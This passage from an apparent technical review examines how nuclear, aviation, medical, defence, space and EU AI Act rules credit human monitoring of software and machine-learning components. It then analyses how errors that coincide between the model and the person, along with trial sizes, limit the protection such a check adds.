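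The NRC accepts a manual action as this backup under four conditions. The company has to validate the action as feasible and reliable. The equipment that supports the operator must be unlikely to suffer from the same software mistake. Operators must be able to reach that equipment, and it must work, under the conditions of the event. The displays and controls must be good enough for operators to keep the plant within its limits. The NRC suggests connecting the manual controls downstream of anything the software mistake could disable, so that the operator's command does not pass through the failed program.

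Whether a human response is feasible depends mostly on time. Suppose the protection system fails to start the emergency cooling, and a calculation shows the fuel reaching its temperature limit after 30 minutes. The operators need 3 minutes to notice, 6 minutes to work out what has happened and 3 minutes to start the pumps by hand. That takes 12 minutes in total, which leaves a margin of 18. If the calculation had given 10 minutes, the company would need an automatic backup of a different design. The time available comes from what the NRC calls best-estimate methods, which use realistic starting conditions. The margin therefore tends to look larger than it would under ordinary accident analysis, which is deliberately pessimistic.

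The NRC published a draft appendix on these calculations for comment in 2009 and reported receiving 12 comments, some of which asked for more guidance on uncertainty in the two times. The final version, published in 2014, is now part of the human factors chapter of the agency's review plan. It describes a four-stage process. The company estimates both times, checks the estimates with walk-throughs or similar trials, tests the action with licensed operators in a control-room simulator, and then makes sure later changes to the plant or its procedures do not invalidate the result.

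For manual actions after a fire, the NRC similarly asks for timed demonstrations in which people carry out the actions as far as possible. A separate US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets time requirements that an operator action must meet before engineers can count it in a safety analysis. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, ANSI/ANS-58.8 also provides a basis for deciding which actions must be automatic.

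The human check can also affect how the NRC rates the equipment. One reason the NRC puts a system in its highest category of safety significance is that a failure could lead directly to an unacceptable accident when no other automatic system is available or no validated manual action exists. A validated action therefore removes one reason for the highest category, but not the others. A system also stays there if the plant's safety analysis credits it with a significant contribution to safety, so adding a manual switch would not give a reactor trip system a low rating. Operators can make more difference for less critical equipment. The NRC gives the example of the control room chiller, whose failure it considers less significant than a reactor trip system failure because staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut down the plant if they need to.

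Under the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a company that replaces an automatic action with a manual one can also expect a human factors review if the change could affect safety.

### Air traffic software

In air traffic control, EUROCAE's *Guidelines for ANS Software Safety Assurance* (ED-153, 2009) similarly bases the assurance level (SWAL) of air navigation software on how bad the worst effect of a failure would be and how likely the failure is to lead to that effect. If a controller would probably notice a missing aircraft label and ask the pilot for the flight's identity, an analyst can argue that the dangerous effect is less likely and the level lower. CEN's *Air Traffic Management* (2010), a draft European standard on these levels, has separate sections on assessing the likelihood and justifying it.

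The argument is harder to make before the manufacturer has a customer. EASA explains that manufacturers build to the level they expect the market to want, and air navigation service providers then choose equipment that meets the level they need. Controllers at a busy approach centre and a quiet regional one may have quite different chances of catching the same error, so the provider can judge better than the manufacturer how much their monitoring should count in the rating.

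### What each field demands

| Field | What the person can earn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Up to two ASIL steps from C3 to C1, or no ASIL at C0 | Expert judgement, or driver trials, often with 20 people |
| Process plants | Usually a tenfold risk reduction, often worth one SIL | A separate alarm, enough time, a procedure, training and tests |
| Nuclear power | Acceptance as a backup, and sometimes a lower significance category | Time margin, separate equipment, validation with crews |
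| Air traffic | A lower likelihood of the effect, and perhaps a lower SWAL | A documented justification of the likelihood |

The nuclear procedure requires the most evidence about the operators, since the company has to test the particular action with trained crews. A process plant can claim its factor of ten under a general convention, without measuring how often its own operators fail. Carmakers may measure drivers directly, but the drivers are untrained members of the public and the trial covers only a few of the situations they will meet.

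Neither the process industry's figure nor the nuclear one measures how well people detect a wrong answer that looks right. In a process plant, an alarm detects the problem and the operator acts on it, while operators in a nuclear control room have separate displays to work from. The one-in-ten figure comes from a task with a loud signal and a written procedure, which is different from checking a neural network's recommendations. The share of drivers who can resist a tug on the steering wheel also comes from a task with an obvious signal. If the network's errors come without a signal, the developer could add a conventional program that raises an alarm when the output leaves a safe range, and then claim the usual credit for the response to that alarm, but only for errors the program can detect.

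None of these fields has a rule for how much credit to give human monitoring of a learned component. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 address learned components in cars but set no controllability figure for them. IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 and above, but this advice does not concern operators.

The NRC's position does not treat machine learning separately, but one of its criteria would be very hard for a neural network to meet. To rule out a shared software mistake by testing alone, a company must try every possible combination and sequence of inputs. Even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible values. A company that put a network into a reactor's protection system would therefore probably need a backup of a different kind. The NRC already accepts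 an operator with independent displays and enough time to act as one such backup.

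## Medicine, defence, space and EU law: when review by a person changes the class

Carmakers and chemical companies put a figure on the human response, while makers of medical, military and space software mostly use categories. They consider whether someone outside the software could stop its errors from causing harm. If they can make a good enough case that someone could, the software moves into a less strict class. The EU's AI Act also has classes, but a human check has much less effect on which one a system falls into.

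### Medical software: assume that it fails

IEC 62304 is an international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. Manufacturers who follow it put each software system in class A, B or C. Under the version amended in 2015, they assume the software will fail with probability 1 and consider only safeguards outside the software.

A system belongs in class A if its failure cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if it can but the result is not an "unacceptable risk after consideration of risk control measures external to the software system". If the risk remains unacceptable, the system belongs in class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury and in class C when it is a serious injury or death. Developers of class A systems don't have to document the architecture or do integration testing. Developers of class C systems must do both and also write a detailed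 design for each unit of the program.

The outside safeguard can be hardware, an independent software system or a health care procedure. Under the original 2006 standard, only hardware could lower the class, so human checks did not count until the amendment.

Suppose a hospital program calculates chemotherapy doses from a patient's height and weight. The manufacturer has to assume that it will someday produce a tenfold overdose, which could kill the patient, so the program starts in class C. Suppose also that a pharmacist recalculates every dose from the prescription and the patient's chart before anyone prepares the drug. If the manufacturer judges the remaining risk acceptable, the program moves to class A rather than B, because B is for less serious harm, not for a partly effective check.

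It is much less clear how good the pharmacist has to be. IEC 62304 gives no miss rate for procedures and no time limit. In the earlier notation, *p* is now 1, so the condition *pm* ≤ *T*(missed) becomes *m* ≤ *T*(missed). On a literal reading, a manufacturer who tolerated one fatal overdose per million doses would need a pharmacist who missed at most one wrong dose in a million, which nobody could show. But manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and often use broad categories instead of numbers.

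ISO 14971 does require manufacturers to verify that a risk control works, and to prefer safe design and protective measures to warnings and instructions. A sentence in the manual telling users to check the dose is therefore a weak basis for class A. The manufacturer also doesn't employ the pharmacist, and an understaffed hospital could drop the second calculation without telling anyone.

The check can also weaken if the manufacturer replaces the formula with a neural network that predicts the best dose from the patient's whole medical record. The pharmacist no longer has a formula to rework and can only judge whether the dose looks plausible. That would probably still catch a tenfold overdose, but perhaps not a dose 30% too high for this patient. The hospital's written procedure may stay the same, but the manufacturer would need to reassess it before claiming class A.

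### US decision support: reviewing the basis of the advice

In the United States, the possibility of human review can take software out of medical device regulation altogether. Congress created this exemption in 2016 for some software that advises health care professionals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document last revised on 29 January 2026. The software must meet all four criteria:

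1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

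For criterion 4, which concerns human review, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the patient's details that are relevant to the recommendation and point out missing or unexpected data.

For example, a program might recommend treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's diagnosis and test results to clinical guidelines. If it names the guidelines, shows how the patient meets their criteria and reports any missing data, the FDA does not consider it a device. A doctor with enough time and training can follow all of the reasoning.

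The FDA does not rule out machine learning, and it accepts proprietary and complex software if the explanation is adequate. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's medical record and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the user is trained to assess the evidence. The FDA still considers the software a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it used, whether the training and test data suit the patient, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

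A developer could supply all three, which would give the network a much better case for exemption but would probably do little to help a doctor spot a mistake. Test results show how well the network does on average, and a list of influential variables shows what mattered, but neither shows whether the network weighed this patient's facts sensibly. The doctor can check that directly with the kidney program. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but it does not ask them to measure how many errors doctors catch.

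The FDA is stricter about time. It does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet criterion 4, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Software that raises an alarm for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore remains a device even if it explains its output well.

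The line between urgent and non-urgent use is unclear. The FDA is willing to forgo oversight of software that helps with planning by estimating the risk of death in the 90 days after a lung transplant, but not of software that guides immediate care by predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA moved the time limit from criterion 3 to criterion 4 in January without defining "time-critical". A tool for decisions that doctors make within a few hours could fall on either side.

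A good human check is not always enough either. Software that marks suspicious spots on a lung scan fails criterion 1 even if a radiologist examines the scan first. Failing the test makes the software a device but does not by itself give it a high rating. The manufacturer then has to classify it under the ordinary rules, which can include IEC 62304.

### Defence: who has to act, and how soon

The US Department of Defense uses MIL-STD-882E, a system safety standard from 2012 with a 2023 amendment. Engineers grade the severity of a possible accident and choose a software control category, which reflects how much authority the software has. The severity and control category together determine a software criticality index from 1 (strictest) to 5. The table shows the index for the two highest severities.

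| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nobody can step in to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 |
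| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety-significant information | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. They can omit the code analysis at index 2, and also the design analysis at index 3. At index 4 they only need safety-specific testing.

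Flying a military transport aircraft into a mountain would be catastrophic. If software meant to prevent this takes control and the pilots cannot intervene, it is in category 1. If it displays a warning and the pilots must pull up at once, it is in category 2, which covers displays "requiring immediate operator entity to execute a predetermined action". The index is 1 in both cases, so relying on the pilots to respond doesn't reduce the developer's work. If the aircraft also has independent terrain warnings that work in time, the software could move to category 3 and index 2. A planning tool that only suggests routes with more clearance might be in category 4 and get index 3, if safety doesn't depend on the crew correcting it.

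The definition of category 2 assumes that the time available to the operator "does not exceed" the time needed for an adequate response. The nuclear regulator takes nearly the opposite approach, giving operators credit when they have time to spare. An operator with no spare time adds little protection, so it makes sense that category 2 does not lower the rating for a catastrophic accident.

Developers of learned components will often want category 4, which covers information that "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap". Suppose a network labels radar contacts as friendly or hostile, and an officer decides whether to fire. The network only provides information, but if it labels a friendly aircraft as hostile and the officer will fire unless they notice the mistake, avoiding the accident arguably requires the officer to act. Category 2 or 3 would fit better, depending on whether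 the officer has independent evidence, such as a radio reply from the aircraft, and enough time to use it.

Category 2 gives index 1 and category 4 gives index 3. For a neural network, the main practical difference is that index 1 requires analysis of the design and code, but reading the code that runs the network reveals little about which aircraft it will mislabel.

### Space: a procedure as a compensating provision

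European space projects commonly use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Engineers grade each function from I to IV by how severe its failure would be, then assign the software a criticality category from A to D. If the software is the only means of performing a category I function, it gets category A. Software for a category II function gets B, and software for a category III function gets C.

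The software can drop one category if the project has a compensating provision, meaning other hardware, other software or an operational procedure that prevents or mitigates the failure. Compensating software has to meet the original, higher category, much like the automatic monitors in aviation. A procedure has no category of its own, but the project has to show that it is effective in all conditions and that there is always "sufficient time for the compensating provisions to intervene". Engineers may not use an estimate of how likely the software is to fail to justify a lower category.

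Suppose a neural network points the solar panels of a satellite in low orbit. If it points them the wrong way for too long, the battery runs out and the mission ends, which makes this a category II function. The network therefore needs category B unless the ground team can rescue the satellite with a simple backup mode.

In this invented example, the satellite passes over the ground station for 10 minutes in every 100. In the worst case, the network fails just after a pass. On the next pass, 100 minutes later, the team sees the battery charge falling. The team needs 40 minutes to diagnose the problem, and by then the satellite is out of reach. The team sends the backup command on the following pass, 200 minutes after the failure. If the battery lasts five hours, the team has 100 minutes to spare and the network can go down to category C. If it lasts three hours, the command comes 20 minutes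 too late and the network stays at B.

The project also has to check whether one fault could stop the procedure from working. If the network can turn the satellite so that its antenna faces away from Earth, the satellite may not receive the command. The team might therefore need a second antenna that works at any angle.

This kind of human check suits learned components relatively well. The team only has to notice a falling battery voltage, which a separate sensor measures, and it has time to respond before the loss becomes permanent. It does not have to understand the network or judge its chosen panel angle. The same network on a spacecraft far from Earth, with one short contact a week, would probably get no credit for a ground procedure.

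### The EU AI Act: review as a duty

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement.

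For the listed uses, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The class depends on the system's intended purpose, and adding a reviewer does not change that purpose. A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system does at least one of the following:

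- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment "without proper human review".
- It prepares for an assessment without making one.

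How people use the system can help show that its task is limited enough, but counts for little beyond that. The exemptions never apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, health or performance at work.

If a tool finds the relevant law and internal guidelines for officials deciding on welfare benefits, its task may be preparatory, and the provider can claim the exemption. If it recommends granting or refusing a particular application, the European Commission treats it as playing a decisive role. The tool is then high-risk even if an experienced official reads every file and can reject any recommendation. In aviation, a good enough human response could lower the rating of a similar recommendation.

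*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for AI, reports that the draft denies relief when the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output. The draft's passages on human involvement and on the exemptions contain no such test. They are stricter than Bauer's reading implies, because even full power to overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The closest requirement is for "proper" review in the third exemption, which means that the reviewer must consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the system's output, and the system must explain the discrepancies it flags.

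The guidelines are also not final. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and its web page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), still presented it as a draft in early September. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

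For regulated products, classification depends on what the system is for and what happens if it fails. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI system optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but if a failure could produce carbon monoxide, it is a safety component. A system that only schedules the heating is not one, because a failure would waste the household's money or make the home less comfortable.

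The Article 6(3) exemptions do not apply to this route, but a human check can still matter indirectly because the AI Act builds on the risk classes in existing product law. If a check lowers a product's class far enough that no outside body has to assess the product, its AI is no longer high-risk by this route. Lowering the IEC 62304 class would not be enough by itself, because EU medical device law has separate classes.

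Once a system is classed as high-risk, Article 14 requires human oversight. The provider must supply a system that lets overseers understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

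It is hard to tell whether such oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test it. An auditor can use a checklist, which might include a stop button and training on automation bias. This is cheap, but a system could pass even if its overseers never catch an error. Alternatively, researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they notice and correct bad outputs. This would give much better evidence, but it costs more, and the result may not apply to another workplace or a new version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

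### Who must see what, and in how much time

| Scheme | What the person needs to see | Time | What a successful check changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Enough to catch the failure through a procedure outside the software | No stated limit, but enough to keep the risk acceptable | The class, often straight to A |
| FDA criterion 4 | The inputs, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and the relevant facts about the patient | Enough to review the basis, which excludes urgent decisions | Device status, if the software meets the other three criteria |
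| MIL-STD-882E | Redundant, independent information for category 3 | Enough for safeguards to work within any time-critical period | The control category, and usually the index |
| ECSS | Whatever the procedure needs, in all conditions | Enough to prevent or mitigate the effects in every situation | One criticality category |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's limits, its anomalies and the meaning of its output | No stated limit | Nothing, because oversight is a duty |

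The ECSS and FDA tests differ most in where the person's information comes from. A space project must show that its procedure works in all conditions, which is difficult if the ground team relies on data from the faulty software. The FDA lets a doctor review the basis of a recommendation using the software's own explanation.

For example, a network might recommend a weekly dose of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, and list the test results that most influenced the recommendation. If the laboratory has put another patient's result in the record, the explanation will still be complete and the recommendation will still follow from it, so a doctor who reviews them carefully could approve the wrong dose. A new blood sample a few days later could reveal the error, because it measures the drug's effect on the right patient and does not depend on the old record.

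## How much protection a human check adds when errors coincide

In the warfarin example, one misplaced laboratory result misleads both the software and the doctor about a patient. The doctor may be careful with every other patient and still give no protection to that one. An engineer who wants credit for a human check therefore has to know how often the person fails on the same cases as the model, which the person's average miss rate does not show.

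### Multiplying two averages

Let *x* stand for a single case, such as one altitude suggestion or one patient's record. Two numbers describe what can go wrong on it:

- *m*(*x*) is the model's error rate on that case, meaning the chance that its output is wrong.
- *h*(*x*) is the person's miss rate on that case, meaning the chance that the person fails to notice or correct a wrong output there.

(In the earlier aviation formulas, *m* was the miss rate. That is now *h*.)

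An error gets through on case *x* if the model errs and the person then misses it, which has probability *m*(*x*)*h*(*x*). The rate of uncaught errors for the whole service is E[*m*(*x*)*h*(*x*)], the average of this product over all cases, weighted by how often each case comes up.

Developers usually know the two separate averages, E[*m*] and E[*h*], and it is tempting to multiply them. The covariance, written Cov(*m*, *h*), measures how wrong that is. For each case, take how far *m* lies above its average, multiply by how far *h* lies above its own average, and average the results. Multiplying out the brackets gives

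E[*m*(*x*)*h*(*x*)] = E[*m*]E[*h*] + Cov(*m*, *h*).

The covariance is zero if the two rates are unrelated, positive if the person tends to miss errors more often on cases where the model errs more, and negative if the person tends to miss them less often on those cases.

In an example with invented figures, a model errs in 1 case in 1,000 and a person misses 1 in 10 of its errors. If the person's misses are unrelated to the model's errors, 1 case in 10,000 gets through with an error. In a second version, 1% of cases are hard for both. On these, the model's error rate is 0.0901 and the person's miss rate is 0.595. On the other 99%, the rates are 0.0001 and 0.095. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The table shows the results for a million cases.

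| | Cases | Model errors | Share the person misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10,000 | 901 | 59.5% | 536 |
| Easy | 990,000 | 99 | 9.5% | 9 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 54.5% | 545 |

About 5.5 errors per 10,000 cases now get through, so the person cuts errors by a factor of 1.8 rather than 10. The reduction is small because nine-tenths of the model's errors occur in the 1% of cases where the person is also weak.

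The 54.5% in the bottom row is the share of the system's actual errors that the person fails to stop, which is the miss rate needed for certification. A developer who planted wrong outputs evenly across ordinary cases and counted the ones people missed would measure a miss rate of 10%. Both figures are correct, but only the first belongs in a safety calculation. In principle, a person who misses 10% on average could stop all of this model's errors or none of them, depending on which cases the person misses.

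### What engineers learned from diverse software

Software engineers faced the problem of coinciding errors long before anyone proposed neural networks for aircraft. They hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review the results in *Modeling software design diversity* (2001).

In a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, each input has a difficulty, which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two teams that never communicate produce programs that fail independently on any given input. Across all inputs, the programs still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because when one fails, the input was probably hard, and the other is more likely to fail on a hard input. The chance that both fail is the square of the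 average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, which is the covariance formula with the same difficulty for both programs.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the effect of coinciding errors with a small program that can receive only five inputs. A single version fails with probability 0.0058. If two versions failed independently, both would fail with probability about 0.00003, but the true figure is 0.0037. Adding the second version therefore removes about a third of the failures, rather than the more than 99% that independence would imply.

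Experiments show the same effect, though less dramatically. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that voted by majority were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions. In another experiment, a second version masked about 70% of the failures of the first. Diversity helped in both experiments, but nobody could have calculated how much from the reliability of the separate versions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that two versions that each fail once in 1,000 times do not make a system that fails once in a million, and that engineers have to measure the reliability of the pair.

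A person and a neural network differ much more than two programmers do, which is the best argument for human checks. Littlewood and Miller extended the earlier model to versions built by different methods, and the covariance in their formula can be negative, meaning that one version tends to do well where the other does badly. In the invented example, suppose the person misses 1% of the errors on the model's hard cases and about 10.1% elsewhere, so that the average stays at 10%. About 0.2 errors in 10,000 cases then get through, and the person cuts errors by a factor of about 53. A camera network that takes a shadow for a lane marking might be in this position, because few drivers make that mistake. Fog, darkness and faulty shared data are more likely to make both fail. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, so a developer who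 wants credit for one has to demonstrate it.

Engineers can safely multiply the two probabilities, one for the system and one for its monitor, in one situation. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, describes a theory that he and Littlewood developed for a complicated system watched by a simple monitor. The theory uses the probability that the monitor contains any fault, because a monitor with no faults catches the errors it was built to catch in easy and hard cases alike. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, and the main system errs in 1 case in 1,000, the chance that an error gets through is at most one in a million, even if a faulty monitor would miss everything. Multiplying works because whether the monitor contains a fault does not depend on the case. The same calculation can't be used for a pilot, because every pilot sometimes misses errors,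 and how often depends on the case.

### Readers and computers in breast screening

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to the reading of breast X-rays. A computer marks features that might indicate cancer, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. A failure occurs when the reader does not recall a patient who has cancer.

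Their worked example has realistic orders of magnitude but does not describe a real product. It divides cancers into two classes.

| Class | Share in trial | Share in practice | Computer misses | Reader misses if the computer did | Reader misses if the computer did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

The computer misses 10.4% of cancers in the mix found in practice. Without a correct prompt, the reader misses 25.2%, averaged over all cancers. Both miss 4.8% of cancers, rather than the 2.6% expected if their errors were independent, because the computer's misses are concentrated in the difficult class.

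The mix of cases also changes how skilled the reader appears. Of the cancers that the computer misses, the reader misses 61% in the trial and 46% in practice, although the reader and the computer are the same in both. The rates differ because the trial has twice the share of difficult cancers. A trial with mostly errors that were easy to catch would give a miss rate that was too low. The miss rate applies only to a particular mix of cases, so a hospital or airline with a different mix needs to recalculate it.

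In the same example, improving the computer helps more with difficult cancers than with easy ones, because readers depend on it mostly for the difficult ones. Making the computer ten times less likely to miss easy cancers lowers the share of all cancers that the reader fails to recall from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are only a tenth of the total.

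Strigini and colleagues warn that a class labelled "difficult" may contain some cancers that both the reader and the computer usually find and others that both usually miss. The reader would then seem to be following the computer when both are responding to the X-ray. If a developer's safety case assumes that the human and the system fail independently within such a mixed class, the calculation leaves out part of the covariance and gives the human check too much credit.

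### The checker in nuclear risk analysis

Nuclear engineers have long used standard figures for how often a checker misses someone else's error. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, in a draft for the NRC titled *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The final edition of 1983 puts the chance of a miss at 0.1 for a routine check with written materials and 0.2 without them. The chance is 0.05 for a one-off check when something has alerted the checker, and 0.01 for a check that requires active participation, such as taking a measurement. A second checker on a routine task gets a miss rate of 0.5, and further checkers get no credit.

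These figures apply to tasks such as confirming that a colleague has left a valve open. They offer some support for the process industry's usual factor of ten and indicate what makes a check stronger. A pilot who glances at a suggested altitude is doing something like the routine check, while one who looks up the aircraft's ceiling in a performance table is closer to the active check.

THERP also has formulas for dependence, which raise the estimated probability of a failure when an earlier, related action has already failed. If *N* is the failure probability for an independent action, the adjusted probabilities are as follows.

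| Dependence | Formula | *N* = 0.1 | *N* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The person in the first worked example, who misses 10% on average but 54.5% of the model's actual errors, almost exactly matches the formula for high dependence. Each formula also sets a minimum miss rate. With low dependence the minimum is 1 in 20, however skilled the checker is, so the check can reduce errors by at most a factor of 20. A developer who claims a larger reduction is assuming zero dependence, even if that assumption isn't written in the safety case.

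The weights in the formulas are rough. Swain and Guttmann gave no documented technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data arrived, but analysts have kept using them unchanged. THERP also addresses dependence between human actions, and nobody has established that its levels describe a person checking a neural network. The formulas are useful for showing how sensitive a claim is to a little dependence, but a developer cannot use them to determine which level applies.

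### How far a factor of ten goes in aviation

In aviation, the permitted probabilities of adjacent severity classes differ by a factor of 100. Suppose a learned component's errors are a major condition if pilots catch them and a hazardous one if they do not, and the component errs at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the most that a major condition allows. Missed errors may occur at no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour, so pilots can miss at most 1 in 100. THERP's routine checker misses 1 in 10, which is ten times too many. The 54.5% miss rate from the worked example is about 55 times too high. If a caught error is only minor but a missed one is still hazardous, and the component errs as often as a minor condition allows, pilots can miss at most 1 in 10,000.

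Current practice mostly avoids this comparison by treating a qualifying pilot response as certain. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues describe this as relying on a "deterministic transfer of authority" from an automated function to a human. They expect this approach to become harder to defend as automated functions take on more complex tasks, partly because the pilots' assessment of the aircraft's state can differ from the automation's.

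Coinciding errors can affect an otherwise careful safety analysis, as the example of a learned sign detector shows. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives performance targets for a network that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the crew. The pilots' own lookout is the primary safeguard, and the alert is an extra layer in case they are distracted. Partly for that reason, the analysis treats both a lost alert and a wrong one as minor. The network's share of the resulting probability budget allows it to miss a sign about 2 times in 10,000.

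Distraction has little to do with how legible a sign is, so the two safeguards may well be nearly independent when pilots are merely busy. Heavy rain, however, can make a sign harder for both to read. Assume that the network just meets its target on each sign and that pilots overlook one sign in 1,000. If the two are unrelated, both miss one sign in 5 million. If all of the network's misses happen in rain, where pilots overlook one sign in 50, both miss one in 250,000, 20 times as often. The network would still meet Pai's target, which covers only the network's performance.

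### How many trials a miss rate needs

The calculation for driver trials also works for miss rates. To claim with 95% confidence that people miss at most a share *h* of the errors, a developer needs about 3/*h* independent trials without a miss.

| Miss rate claimed | Trials with no misses | Cases needed if the model errs once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 299,000 |
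| 0.001 | 2,995 | About 3 million |

A 1-in-100 miss rate separates adjacent aviation classes. Showing with 95% confidence that a crew's miss rate is no higher than that takes 299 trials if the crew misses nothing and 473 if it misses once. Each trial must include a wrong output that the crew does not know is coming.

Engineers do run tests this large on machines. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate of 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and report that engineers completed such a test on the computerised protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. A computer can go through thousands of simulated emergencies without learning from them, but a pilot who has caught one planted error will look for the next, so ten pilots with 30 trials each do not provide 300 independent trials.

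The same arithmetic applies to road testing. American drivers travelled about 85 million miles per death in 2016. According to the blog post *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), a self-driving car would need to drive 255 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does as well, or 403 million if one death occurs. The count should generally restart after any change that affects safety, including retraining a learned component. The post is drawn from the paper *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019).

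Developers can plant errors instead of waiting for natural ones, but volunteers who expect errors usually perform better than people at work, partly because they are more alert, as in driver trials. Developers can also plant only the errors they have thought of, which tend to be recognisable. In the breast-screening trials that Strigini and colleagues discuss, cancers were much more common than in ordinary screening, where the rate is below 1%. This kept the trials short but may have changed how the people reading the scans behaved.

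Part of the difference remains even if people are equally attentive in both settings. Suppose that half of the wrong outputs look slightly odd, and so do 5% of the correct ones. In a trial where a fifth of the outputs are wrong, an odd-looking output is wrong 71% of the time, and a sensible volunteer will challenge it. In service, where one output in 1,000 is wrong, an odd-looking output is wrong about 1% of the time. A worker who challenged every one would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real error, and would soon stop. The worker can be as competent as the volunteer and still have good reason to let most odd-looking outputs pass.

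### Koopman's objection and the case for a modest credit

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, describes a "human filter" pitfall in the same series of posts. When people operate a system, they avoid situations that it handles badly and correct problems before they become incidents, so the operating record leaves out much of what could go wrong. For example, if an automatic braking system works badly on tight bends but drivers habitually slow down for them, the record will contain few signs of the fault. The fault would appear once an automated car took the bends faster.

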